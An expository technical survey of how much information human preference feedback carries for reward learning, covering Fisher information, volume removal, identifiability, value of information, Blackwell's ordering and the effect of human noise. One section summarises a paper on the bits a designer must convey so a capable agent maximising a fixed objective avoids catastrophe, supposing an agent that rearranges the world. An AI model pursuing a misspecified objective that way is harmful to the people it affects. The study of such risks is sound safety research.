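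Maximising the determinant also gives some protection for predictions. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 1960 theorem by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz about the best way to divide effort among possible measurements x. Let M be the average of x xᵀ under a given division. The division that maximises det M also makes the largest value of xᵀM⁻¹x equal to d, the number of weights. The variance of a prediction about x is proportional to xᵀM⁻¹x. The average of xᵀM⁻¹x under any division is d, so no division can have a lower maximum. The theorem applies directly when every measurement has the same noise, but for comparisons the factor q(1 − q) varies between questions.

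That factor also depends on the weights the learner is trying to find. Learners usually substitute their current best estimate, which can mislead them. At β = 1, a learner that believes two options are tied when their utilities differ by 5 would expect a Fisher information of 0.25, but the true value is 0.007. The paper on lotteries avoids this problem by using an information matrix defined without the unknown parameter.

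Shen and colleagues do insert estimates, and they treat everything before the last layer of a neural reward model as fixed features. They tested eight ways of choosing comparisons, including one that uses mutual information, on two datasets and three language models. Two methods from classical experimental design achieved state-of-the-art performance and were stable across set-ups. Comparing replies to different prompts, instead of only to the same prompt, made each label more useful.

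### When Fisher information and mutual information agree

If the learner's beliefs about a utility gap have variance v and cover a narrow range, one answer carries about Fv / (2 ln 2) bits, or 0.72Fv, where F is the Fisher information. The earlier learner, with equally likely gaps of 1 and −1, has v = 1. At β = 1, F is 0.25 midway between the two gaps, so the approximation gives 0.18 bits, close to the exact figure of 0.16. At β = 3, the exact figure is 0.72 bits but the approximation gives 1.62, which is impossible because the learner had only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with. The approximation works only if the answer's probability changes almost linearly over the range the learner considers plausible.

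The two measures also agree after many answers if the prior is smooth and the data can identify the weights. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the total Fisher information. A normal distribution in d dimensions with covariance matrix Σ has entropy ½ log₂[(2πe)ᵈ det Σ]. Quadrupling the determinant of the Fisher information lowers this entropy by 1 bit, so the question that raises the determinant most also lowers entropy most. Shen and colleagues use this fact to connect the determinant criterion to the mutual-information method of Houlsby and colleagues. The same fact means that, with a single weight, each extra bit requires four times as many answers in total.

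Fisher information and information gain differ when the learner's beliefs are far from a normal distribution. Fisher information grows without limit, in proportion to the number of answers, while a learner choosing between two candidate utility functions can gain at most 1 bit in total. Beliefs can also fall into separate clusters, for instance if the learner thinks a person either loves speed or hates it. Fisher information computed at an estimate inside one cluster measures how well an answer would refine that estimate, but not whether the answer would show that the other cluster is correct.

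### Excluded volume

If the person never errs, a choice of a over b implies that w·x > 0. The weights that satisfy this inequality fill a half-space with a flat boundary through the origin, and the answer excludes all the weights on the other side. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number does not change any choice, so *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) keeps them inside a ball of radius 1. If the learner considers all the weights in the ball equally likely, an error-free answer that excludes half of them provides exactly 1 bit. Every possible first question does this, because its boundary passes through the centre of the ball. Excluded volume therefore does not help the learner choose between a first question whose options differ greatly and one whose options hardly differ.

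Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, adapted the idea to people who make mistakes. An answer then cuts nothing away completely, but it multiplies the probability density at each w by the probability of that answer under w, which is at most 1. Before rescaling, the beliefs add up to less than they did, and the shortfall is the "volume removed". As Bıyık and Sadigh restate the rule, the robot picks the pair of options that maximises

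min { E[1 − P(a | w)], E[1 − P(b | w)] },

where E is an average over its current beliefs. Taking the minimum guarantees a certain removal whichever answer arrives. In a simulated driving task in 2017, Sadigh and colleagues found that their robot learned faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively.

The average of P(a | w) over the beliefs is P(a), the probability the learner assigns to answer a in advance. The score is therefore the smaller of P(a) and P(b), and it reaches its maximum of ½ when the learner considers the two answers equally likely. Two identical options always meet this condition. Bıyık and colleagues prove the general result for K options, using a version of the rule that averages over the answers instead of taking the minimum. Its score is 1 − Σ P(c)², which is at most 1 − 1/K, and K copies of the same trajectory reach that maximum. The rule therefore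 has the same flaw as choosing questions by answer entropy alone. It gives two identical options the same top score as a question on which half of the candidate weights make one answer almost certain and the other half make the opposite answer almost certain.

Robots that used the rule had nevertheless learned well. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the optimisation is difficult because it has many local peaks, so the search usually missed the highest-scoring question, which is useless, and stopped at another. The score also depends on the response curve. To speed up sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the logistic curve with min(1, exp(w·x)) for a choice of a and min(1, exp(−w·x)) for a choice of b. For identical options both expressions equal 1, so a score computed from them would be zero, the lowest possible.

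*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) repeats a guarantee for asking one question at a time. Like the guarantee for mutual information, it rests on diminishing returns, but it promises only that the robot will remove nearly as much volume as possible, which is of little use if a useless question counts as removing half. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) confirmed the advantage of mutual information over volume removal in four simulated tasks and in user studies on three of them. It also found that using mutual information led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

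### What unlimited data would leave open

Some uncertainty remains however many answers the learner collects. A parameter is *identifiable* from a kind of feedback if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) describes a data source as a function f that maps each utility function to the data it would produce in the limit. Utility functions that f maps to the same data are indistinguishable. This divides the space of utility functions into cells, and the learner can at best find out which cell contains the true one.

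This gives a way to rank data sources without a prior. Source f is *no more ambiguous* than source g if any two utility functions that cannot be distinguished using data from f also cannot be distinguished using data from g. Each cell of f then lies inside a cell of g. If the reverse does not hold, f is strictly less ambiguous, and in the limit it provides all the information about the utility function that g does, and more.

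One result is that noisy comparisons can be less ambiguous than perfect ones. Suppose people compare every possible pair of trajectory fragments and follow the Boltzmann model with a known β. With unlimited answers, the learner can find the exact probability of each choice and invert the logistic curve to get the difference in total utility. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment, which is worth zero, then gives the utility of that step. The learner can recover everything except the utility of steps that can never happen. If people never err, the learner sees only the ranking. It cannot recover the scale, and in some environments it cannot distinguish any two utility functions that rank individual steps alike and agree on which steps are worth zero. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of error would not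 reveal the size of a difference.

How much feedback reveals also depends on which options people compare. If they compare only whole trajectories, their comparisons are unaffected by adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the utility of each step. Here γ is the discount factor, which gives later steps less weight, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, with the same number for every starting state. Over a whole trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ(starting state), which is the same for every trajectory. Comparisons of whole trajectories therefore cannot reveal the change, even though it may greatly alter the utility of individual steps.

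Such ambiguity may be harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe the learner's task as another function, g, from utility functions to what the learner has to compute, such as an optimal policy. The data are good enough if any two utility functions that give the same data also give the same result for the task. Most of the common sources pass this test for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. Error-free comparisons fail it if chance affects the outcomes, because a ranking of outcomes, like that of the three holiday cities, does not determine which gambles to take.

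A change of environment makes the test harder to pass. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or Y with equal probability, and the data show only that it is worth 1 on average. The two outcomes could be worth 1 each, or 10 and −8. If Y later becomes 90% likely, the action is worth 1 in the first case and −6.2 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when utility can depend on where an action leads, this problem affects every source, including demonstrations, that reveals no more than the expected long-run value of actions.

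The ordering is only partial, so some pairs of sources can't be ranked. In such a pair, each source allows distinctions that the other doesn't, and Skalse and colleagues show that combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone. The ordering also doesn't show how many answers it would take to approach the limit, and it assumes that the response model is correct.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) choose a distance between utility functions and define the *upper diameter* of a source as the greatest distance between two functions that it cannot distinguish. The *lower diameter* is the diameter of the source's smallest cell, where a cell is a set of functions that the source cannot distinguish from one another. Any two sources can be compared by diameter, but the one with the smaller diameter may not reveal everything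 the other does. Suppose one source reveals only how much a person cares about safety, and leaves a weight on speed anywhere between 0 and 10. Another reveals only the weight on speed, and leaves the weight on safety anywhere between 0 and 1. The second has a much smaller diameter, but only the first can reveal anything about safety.

### Worst-case uninformativeness

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that a yes-or-no test of whether ambiguity is harmless ignores how much harm it does. Two utility functions in the same cell might lead to slightly different policies, and the learner could live with that. They start with the *feasible set*, all the utility functions consistent with the feedback, and a loss L(r, x) that the learner would suffer from output x if r were the true utility function. The *uninformativeness*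 of the feedback for the task is

min over x of max over r of L(r, x), where r ranges over the feasible set.

Minimax loss is the smallest loss the learner can guarantee across all candidate utility functions. A lower value means more informative feedback. The measure requires no prior and is expressed in units of loss rather than bits.

The calculation is easy when the task is to estimate how much better one policy is than another. Let M and m be the largest and smallest values of that difference across the feasible utility functions. The safest estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the uninformativeness is (M − m)/2. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a simulated three-lane road, where a person called Alice places different values on passing a ball, a square and a triangle. The task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. After one demonstration,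 two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, the difference could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is therefore 0.20, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. The true difference is 0.39, so the actual error is 0.19. Picking an arbitrary feasible utility function, which they say most existing methods do, could have led to an error of 1.64.

When the learner outputs a utility function, the one with the smallest worst-case error may not be feasible. For example, if a weight has to be either 0 or 1, reporting 0.5 limits the error to 0.5, even though the learner knows that 0.5 is wrong.

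### Two questions that the measures rank differently

Suppose a robot has to learn two weights. The weight on speed is between −1 and 1, since the person may like or dislike fast movement. The weight on clearance, the distance the robot keeps from obstacles, is between 1 and 3. All combinations are equally likely, and β = 1. The robot can ask the person to choose between two trajectories that differ only in speed, by half a unit, or between two that differ only in clearance, by one unit.

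| | Speed question | Clearance question |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information at the centre of the beliefs | 0.063 | 0.105 |
| Determinant with the prior included (9 before) | 9.19 | 9.31 |
| Mutual information | 0.015 bits | 0.025 bits |
| Volume that an error-free answer excludes | Half | None |
| Volume-removal score | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Weight left open by unlimited answers at β = 1 | Clearance | Speed |
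| Uninformativeness of those answers about a new pair differing by 2 in speed and 1 in clearance | 1 | 2 |
| The same for a pair differing by 1 in speed and 2 in clearance | 2 | 1 |

The determinants start from 9 because a weight spread evenly over a range of 2 has a variance of 1/3, and so a precision of 3.

Excluded volume favours the speed question because a person who never erred would reveal whether they like speed. On the clearance question, they would always choose more clearance, which the robot could have predicted. Fisher information and mutual information favour the clearance question because the person in this example does err, and how often depends on their weight on clearance. They choose the safer trajectory 73% of the time if that weight is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. The two trajectories in the speed question differ less, so the probability of choosing the faster one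 only varies between 38% and 62%.

The ambiguity ordering does not rank the two questions, because each could eventually reveal a weight that the other gives no information about. Uninformativeness ranks them by which weight matters more for the upcoming choice.

At β = 2, the Fisher information is 0.25 for the speed question and 0.07 for the clearance question, and the mutual information is 0.056 and 0.021 bits, respectively. Both measures now rank the speed question higher, as excluded volume does, because the person chooses more clearance so reliably that their choices reveal little about how much they value it. If the person never errs, the ordering also ranks the speed question higher, since it still reveals whether they like speed while the clearance question reveals nothing.

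## What the information is worth for decisions

A learner that has to act can ask how much better it expects to do once it has an answer. The *value of information* is the expected utility of deciding after the answer minus the expected utility of deciding now:

V = Σ P(c) max E[u(a) | c] − max E[u(a)], summing over the possible answers c.

Each maximum is over the actions a open to the learner, and u(a) is uncertain because θ is. The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out this idea in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard objected that Shannon's theory uses only probabilities. News that someone has lost everything on the stock market carries the same number of bits as news that they had whale steak for supper, if the two events were equally likely.

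Suppose a robot has to bring someone coffee or tea. θ has two independent parts, which drink the person wants and whether they like jazz, and each part has two equally likely values. The right drink has utility 10 and the wrong one 0, so the robot's expected utility is 5 if it chooses without asking anything. A question that reveals whether the person likes jazz gives the robot 1 bit of information about θ but is worth nothing, because the robot would bring the same drink whatever the answer. A question about the drink that gets a correct answer 75% of the time gives only 0.19 bits, but it raises the expected utility to 7.5, so it is worth 2.5.

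The value of information is never negative, because the learner can ignore the answer. It is positive only if some answer would change what the learner does. Even a question about the relevant part of θ can have no value. The earlier learner that was 90% sure that option a is better would still be 77% sure after the person picked b. It would choose a whichever option the person picked, so the answer has no value even though it carries 0.06 bits.

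In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract. The company's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. The best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would raise the expected profit by 1/96, while learning the rival bid would raise it by 27/96. Since the rival bid has twice the range, learning it to any given precision takes only one more bit than learning the cost. Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much because it lets the company control whether it wins.

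These figures are averages, and in a 1967 sequel Howard calculated that learning the cost leaves the company worse off in 7 cases out of 32. If the cost is low, for instance, the company bids less than 1.25 and earns less on contracts that a bid of 1.25 would also have won.

### Regret and the choice of questions

*Regret* is the utility a learner loses by not taking the action that is best under the true utility function. Its average over the learner's current beliefs is

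E[max u(a)] − max E[u(a)].

The expected regret is also the value of learning θ exactly, so no amount of questioning can be worth more. The value of a single answer is how much the learner expects it to reduce this regret. In the drinks example, the robot starts with an expected regret of 5, and the answer that is 75% reliable reduces it to 2.5.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used both quantities to advise pregnant women on prenatal testing. The tests detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but can cause a miscarriage, and women differ in how they feel about these outcomes. Clinicians often applied a single "universal" utility function, which had led to a uniform recommendation of testing for women over 35. Asking each woman for her full utility function was also impractical because the model had 108 possible outcomes.

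Their program starts from a prior fitted to other women's utility functions and repeats four steps:

1. It finds the best strategy for its current beliefs, which requires only the mean utility of each outcome.
2. It estimates the expected regret by sampling utility functions and working out what the strategy would lose under each.
3. If the expected regret is below a set threshold, it stops and recommends the strategy.
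4. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information and updates its beliefs.

Each question compares a guaranteed outcome with a lottery, as in the holiday example, and the program has to choose both the outcome and the odds. If the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the expected utility of any strategy is a straight line when plotted against the utility of one outcome. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable odds lie at a point where two of these lines cross, so the program only has to check a finite number of the infinitely many possible odds.

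Chajewska and colleagues tested the program in 2000 on 51 recorded utility functions, fitting the prior to four fifths of them at a time and testing on the rest. With the looser of two thresholds, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and its advice lost an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The worst loss was 0.28. With the stricter threshold, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions and lost 0.001 to 0.015. Most questions were far from the point where the woman would be indifferent, which should make them easier to answer. But the program treated every answer as correct, and Chajewska and colleagues note that people make many errors near indifference.

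A few questions can be enough because a good decision rarely depends on the whole utility function. According to *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, some outcomes cannot occur in a given situation, and the utilities of others hardly affect which action is best.

Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, found something similar in reinforcement learning. They had recorded behaviour but could label only some of its states with rewards, and they judged each set of labels by the performance of the policy trained on it. Labelling a well-chosen fraction of the states was enough to produce near-optimal policies. The most useful labels marked the best route and the ways back to it after a mistake. Repeatedly adding the label that improved the policy most was close to optimal in many cases. This method requires measuring the true performance of each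 trial policy, which a learner unsure of the utility function normally can't do.

Regret can also be used without a prior. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier choose questions to reduce the largest regret the learner could have under any utility function still possible. This quantity is Lazzati and Metelli's uninformativeness when the loss is regret.

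### Rankings that hold for every decision

A source of feedback that is better for one decision may be worse for another. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved exactly when this cannot happen. Source X is at least as valuable as source Y for every decision problem, whatever the actions, utilities and prior, if and only if Y is a *garbling* of X. This means that someone who saw only the answer from X could imitate Y by adding noise:

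P(y | θ) = Σ G(y | x) P(x | θ), summing over the answers x from X.

The noise probabilities G(y | x) must be the same for every θ. For example, an answer that is right 75% of the time is a garbling of one that is right 90% of the time, because flipping the more accurate answer with probability 3/16 makes it right 75% of the time.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If Y is a garbling of X, a learner with X can add the noise itself and then do whatever it would have done with Y, so it can't do worse. For the other direction, we represent each source as a table of the probabilities P(y | θ). The tables obtainable by garbling X form a convex set. If the table for Y lies outside this set, a flat boundary separates it from the set. We then define a decision problem with one action for each answer from Y, where the utilities are the boundary's coefficients divided by the prior probabilities.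 In that problem, a learner with Y does better than any learner with X.

Mutual information agrees with Blackwell's ordering whenever that ordering ranks two sources. If Y is a garbling of X, the data-processing inequality implies that X carries at least as many bits about the utility function as Y does, whatever the prior. The log score leads to the same conclusion, because choosing which probabilities to report is a decision problem.

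Feedback that carries more bits does not always rank higher in Blackwell's ordering, though. Suppose a robot's plan is equally likely to be good or bad for someone. If the robot announces the plan and waits for objections, the person objects to half of the bad plans and none of the good ones. If it asks whether the plan is good, the person answers correctly 75% of the time. Not going ahead with the plan is worth 0.

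| | Wait for an objection | Ask for a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.31 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Value if a good plan is worth 4 and a bad one −10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Value if a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −2 | 0.5 | 0 |

When a bad plan lowers utility by 10, the robot should go ahead only if the plan has at least a 71% chance of being good. A favourable verdict raises the chance to 75%, which is enough, but silence raises it only to 67%. When a bad plan lowers utility by only 2, the robot should go ahead unless the chance is below 17%. An unfavourable verdict leaves the chance at 25%, so the robot would still go ahead, but an objection reduces it to zero, so the robot would stop. Waiting for an objection gives more bits than getting a verdict, but neither source is a garbling of the other.

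Garbling is a hard condition to satisfy when there are many candidate utility functions. For two questions with two possible answers each, it requires the probability of an answer to one question to be a linear function of the probability of an answer to the other. Each candidate gives one pair of probabilities, so with a hundred candidates, a hundred points would have to lie on one straight line. The earlier questions about speed and clearance fail this condition because the answer to each depends on a weight that doesn't affect the answer to the other. Different kinds of feedback usually involve different alternatives, so for most pairs no ranking holds for every purpose.

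Blackwell's condition is also stricter than the ambiguity ordering of Skalse and colleagues, which depends only on what unlimited data would reveal. Under that ordering, answers that are right 75% of the time are as good as answers that are right 90% of the time, since enough of either would identify the correct answer.

### Why bits are still useful

A learner can calculate the value of information only if it knows which decisions it might face and how likely each one is. Suppose the robot might have to choose music instead of a drink, and must ask its question before it finds out which. The right choice is again worth 10. The question about jazz is worth 5 if the decision is about music, and the less reliable question about drinks is worth 2.5 if the decision is about drinks. Asking about jazz is therefore better if the chance of a music decision is above one third. A learner that cannot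 list its future decisions has no such probabilities. Mutual information gives it some reason to ask about jazz, but counting every bit equally is itself a guess about what will matter. Lazzati and Metelli deal with an unknown later use by making the utility function itself the output and measuring the loss by a distance between utility functions, though the designer has to choose that distance.

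Looking only one question ahead can also be misleading. The learner that is 90% sure of option a gains nothing from one or two answers, because even two choices of b leave it 55% sure of a. Three choices of b would lower this to 31% and change its decision. If the person's errors are independent, three answers together are worth about 0.02, on a scale where the two options differ by 1. A learner that asks only when the next answer has positive value would never start, even though mutual information is positive from the first answer.

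The problem is worse when the right action depends on how two facts combine. Suppose one action yields 10 if the two parts of θ have the same value, and another yields 10 if they differ. Learning either part alone is worth nothing, but learning both is worth 5. Each part carries 1 bit about θ, so a learner that chooses questions by the number of bits they provide would ask about both. The effect is smaller for Howard's company, where learning both its cost and the rival bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the 28/96 sum of their separate values.

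Value of information therefore lacks diminishing returns, the property behind the guarantee for choosing questions one at a time by mutual information. Chajewska and colleagues look only one step ahead because, they say, computing a question's full value over all possible later questions and answers is intractable. Their stopping rule avoids this weakness because it depends on the remaining regret, not on the value of the next question. But if regret is high and every question has a one-step value of zero, their method gives no reason to prefer one question to another.

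Bits also put a ceiling on value. If all the utilities lie within a range R, an answer that carries I bits cannot be worth more than

R √(I ln 2 / 2).

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two probability distributions can be when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is small. For the question about drinks, R = 10 and I = 0.19 give an upper bound of 2.6, just above the actual value of 2.5. So an answer with very few bits cannot be worth much, though having many bits doesn't guarantee that an answer is worth anything.

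### A bound on what a designer must convey

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use mutual information to study how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make it safe. The designer states an objective once, before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and maximises the stated objective, without considering that the objective might be wrong. The objective is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them.

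They define a result as catastrophic if its expected true utility falls below a threshold s, which lies between two baselines. The higher baseline is the utility of a policy that reflects no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and do little harm. The lower baseline is the utility that results when a capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to do so.

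Their theorem gives a minimum for the mutual information between the true utility function and the stated objective if the agent is to reach s:

I ≥ (1/p) [s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))].

Here b is the mean true utility at the worse baseline plus half its standard deviation. An agent trying to bring about a given outcome has some average probability of success over possible environments, and p is the highest such average across outcomes. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin tosses, with probabilities s and b of heads.

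A simplified case explains the factor 1/p. Suppose each outcome independently has a 1% chance of being safe, with utility 1, and otherwise has utility 0. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The designer does not know which, so the objective has to rank a safe outcome first in group after group. For the agent to end up safe half the time, this takes at least

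0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.3 bits

per group, or 2.3 million bits in all. At no more than 1 bit each, the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues justify this step with the data-processing inequality, which implies that an objective built from a message of k bits cannot carry more than k bits about the true utility function. In their example of software for an electricity grid, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

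Meeting the bound is necessary for avoiding catastrophe but not sufficient. A designer could convey millions of bits about things that don't affect the agent's choices, such as the person's taste in jazz, and still get a catastrophe.

The size of the bound depends mainly on the assumption that utilities are independent across outcomes, so the agent can't learn about one outcome's utility from another's. Most of the robots described earlier use nearly the opposite assumption, that a few weights determine the utility of every outcome. If the true utility function is one of 1,000 known candidates, 10 bits are enough to identify it, however many outcomes there are.

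Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes that form clusters, with the same utility within each cluster and independent utilities between them. In the extended bound, p is the highest average probability of reaching a cluster instead of a single outcome. They argue that this change hardly lowers the bound, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But every policy leads to some cluster, so with 1,000 clusters p must be at least 1/1,000. With the same s and b as before, the bound is then at most about 2,300 bits. An astronomical bound requires an astronomical number of clusters with independent utilities. The paper does not establish that human preferences have this structure, but its claim to cover any objective that current AI development produces depends on it.

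The theorem also assumes that the true utility function is independent of what the environment makes possible. People have arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so what those surroundings make possible may be evidence of what they want.

The bound applies to agents that maximise their objective without restraint. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an objective with arbitrarily little information can improve on the better baseline if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to uninformed behaviour. The proof requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true utility, since otherwise the agent would gain nothing by choosing among them.

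Fixing the objective in advance also greatly increases the minimum number of bits. In the simplified case, if the designer could answer questions after the agent had found out which group was attainable, the objective would have to cover only that group, and the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. As a remedy, Marklund and colleagues suggest an agent that keeps learning about preferences and asks about outcomes it is unsure of.

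## How the rationality of the feedback giver changes the information

How much a comparison reveals depends on how the person makes choices. A more rational person is often more informative, but mistakes sometimes carry information that perfect choices would not. To separate this effect from the harm caused by a bad model, we assume from here on that the learner knows the true response model, including the exact value of β.

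The table gives the mutual information, in bits, between the utility function and one choice of a or b by a person who follows the Boltzmann model. In both columns, the learner starts with two equally likely utility functions. In one column, option a is better under one function and b is better under the other. In the other column, a is better under both functions, but by different amounts.

| β | Gap u(a) − u(b) is 1 or −1 | Gap is 1 or 2 |
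|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Infinity | 1 | 0 |

When the candidates disagree about the order, more rationality always helps, whatever decision the learner faces. At β = 3 the person picks the better option 95% of the time. Flipping 24% of those answers at random would reduce this to 73%, the figure for β = 1, so the answers at β = 1 are a garbling of the answers at β = 3.

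### Why the information grows with β²

In the first few rows, doubling β roughly quadruples the information. Xing proves this as a general rule for small β. The logistic curve is nearly straight around its centre, so a person with gap Δ picks a with a probability of about ½ + βΔ/4. The learner does not know Δ and expects a with a probability of about ½ + βμ/4, where μ is the average gap according to its beliefs. Mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two predictions. For two coins that are both nearly fair, with probabilities p and q of heads, the divergence is about 2(p − q)² in natural-log units, or *nats* (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Here p − q is β(Δ − μ)/4, so the divergence is β²(Δ − μ)²/8. Averaging over Δ turns (Δ − μ)² into the variance:

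I ≈ β² Var(Δ) / 8 nats = 0.18 β² Var(Δ) bits.

This is the earlier approximation from Fisher information, with F at its small-β value of β²/4. The variance is 1 in the first column of the table and 0.25 in the second. At β = 0.1 the rule gives 0.0018 and 0.00045 bits, both nearly exact. At β = 1 it is still close for the first column, but its value of 0.045 bits for the second is far too high. This is because the average gap of 1.5 puts the person on the flatter part of the curve.

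Under this rule, the information in an answer depends on how much the candidate utility functions disagree about the utility gap between the options, not on the size of the gap. If every candidate puts a ahead by 5, the variance is zero and the answer provides no information. A learner facing a person with half the β needs four times as many answers unless it finds options on which the candidates' gaps are spread twice as widely.

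Xing's version also covers people who are biased towards one answer regardless of the utilities, such as the option they see first. If the bias alone would make them pick that option with probability q₀, the factor 1/8 becomes q₀(1 − q₀)/2. Someone whose bias alone would make them pick the first option 80% of the time gives 36% less information than someone with no bias, even though the learner knows about the bias and corrects for it.

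β can vary widely between people. Xing reanalysed a 2017 experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Fitted to each person separately, β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 per unit of difference. In the set-up of the first column, an answer from the least reliable person would carry 0.036 bits and one from the most reliable 0.66 bits, more than 18 times as much. Under the rule, the ratio would be 36, but the information grows more slowly with β as it approaches the ceiling of 1 bit.

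### The least number of answers

The same quantities limit how few answers can settle a question. Suppose the learner wants to know whether the gap is δ or −δ, and will accept a probability of error of at most α in either case. Xing's lower bound takes four steps:

1. Let q be the probability of picking the better option. The divergence between the two predictions for one answer is D = (2q − 1) ln[q/(1 − q)], which equals βδ tanh(βδ/2).
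2. For n independent answers the divergence is nD.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, no event can differ in probability between the two cases by more than √(nD/2).
4. A test with errors of at most α needs an event whose probability differs by at least 1 − 2α, namely the event that the test reports δ.

Putting the last two steps together gives

n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / [βδ tanh(βδ/2)] ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²).

With δ = 1 and an error of 5%, the first of these bounds is 4 answers at β = 1 and 325 at β = 0.1. The best test, taking the majority answer, needs 11 answers at β = 1 and about 1,080 at β = 0.1. The bound is therefore too low by a factor of about three, but the number of answers needed does grow with 1/β².

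For a larger set of candidates, Xing uses Fano's inequality. A learner needs at least (1 − α) log₂ M − 1 bits to pick the true utility function from M equally likely ones with an error of at most α. For 1,000 candidates and an error of 10%, that is 8.0 bits. Xing bounds the information in each answer by the largest divergence between any two candidates' predictions. If β = 0.1 and all gaps lie between −1 and 1, this bound is 0.0072 bits, so the learner needs at least 1,106 answers. However, no answer under these conditions carries more than the 0.0018 bits found above, which raises the minimum to about 4,400. This limit applies even if the learner chooses each question based on all the earlier answers.

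### Mistakes that reveal the strength of a preference

In the second column of the table, all the information comes from how often the person errs, which is evidence of how strong the preference is. The information rises to a peak of 0.034 bits at a β of about 1.6, then falls to zero. When β is very low, the person errs nearly half the time whether the gap is 1 or 2, and when β is very high, they hardly ever err in either case.

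Economists have long used this idea to get from choices to a cardinal utility function, meaning one with meaningful distances. Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) is about this idea. According to Baccelli and Mongin (2016), the philosopher Patrick Suppes explored routes to cardinal utility including random choice and choice under uncertainty.

Learning the size of a gap from choices is slow. At β = 1, telling whether the gap is 1 or 2 with a 5% chance of error takes roughly 70 answers, compared with 11 to tell which option is better when the gap is 1 or −1. This method also works only if the learner already has some idea of which option is better. In the tilted-bar experiment, each size of difference favoured either bar equally often, so people's choices split evenly at every size. Xing found that one choice carried 0.33 bits about the signed difference but only 0.0001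 bits about its size. The time people took to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size, because they decided faster when the difference was large.

A better question can also remove the advantage of noise. Suppose the learner adds something to option b that it knows is worth 1.5. If the gap was 1, b is now better than a by 0.5, and if the gap was 2, a is still better by 0.5. A perfect maximiser's answer now gives the full 1 bit, and the answer of a person with β = 1 gives 0.044 bits, compared with 0.026 for the original question. Noise was an advantage only because someone who never errs would answer the original question the same way under both candidates. A learner that can design its questions, or offer lotteries as in the holiday example, has little need of noise, but one that watches people act in surroundings it did not choose may be unable to do either.

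### Biased planners

Random mistakes are only one way to fall short of rationality. Chan and colleagues compared several others by starting from the *Bellman equation*, which describes how a perfect planner values a situation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summing over the possible next states s′.

V(s) is the most utility, on average, that the person can still get from state s. The planner scores each action a by adding the utility r of the next step to the discounted value of the state it leads to. Changing each part of the equation separately produces a different bias.

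| Part of the equation | What the biased person does |
|---|---|
| Maximum | Follows the Boltzmann model instead of always taking the best action |
| Probabilities P | Misjudges how far they control events, or expects good (or bad) outcomes too often |
| Utility r | Feels losses and gains unequally, and responds less and less to larger amounts |
| Sum of r and future value | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
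| Discounting | Gives the future too little weight, looks only a few steps ahead, or discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future |

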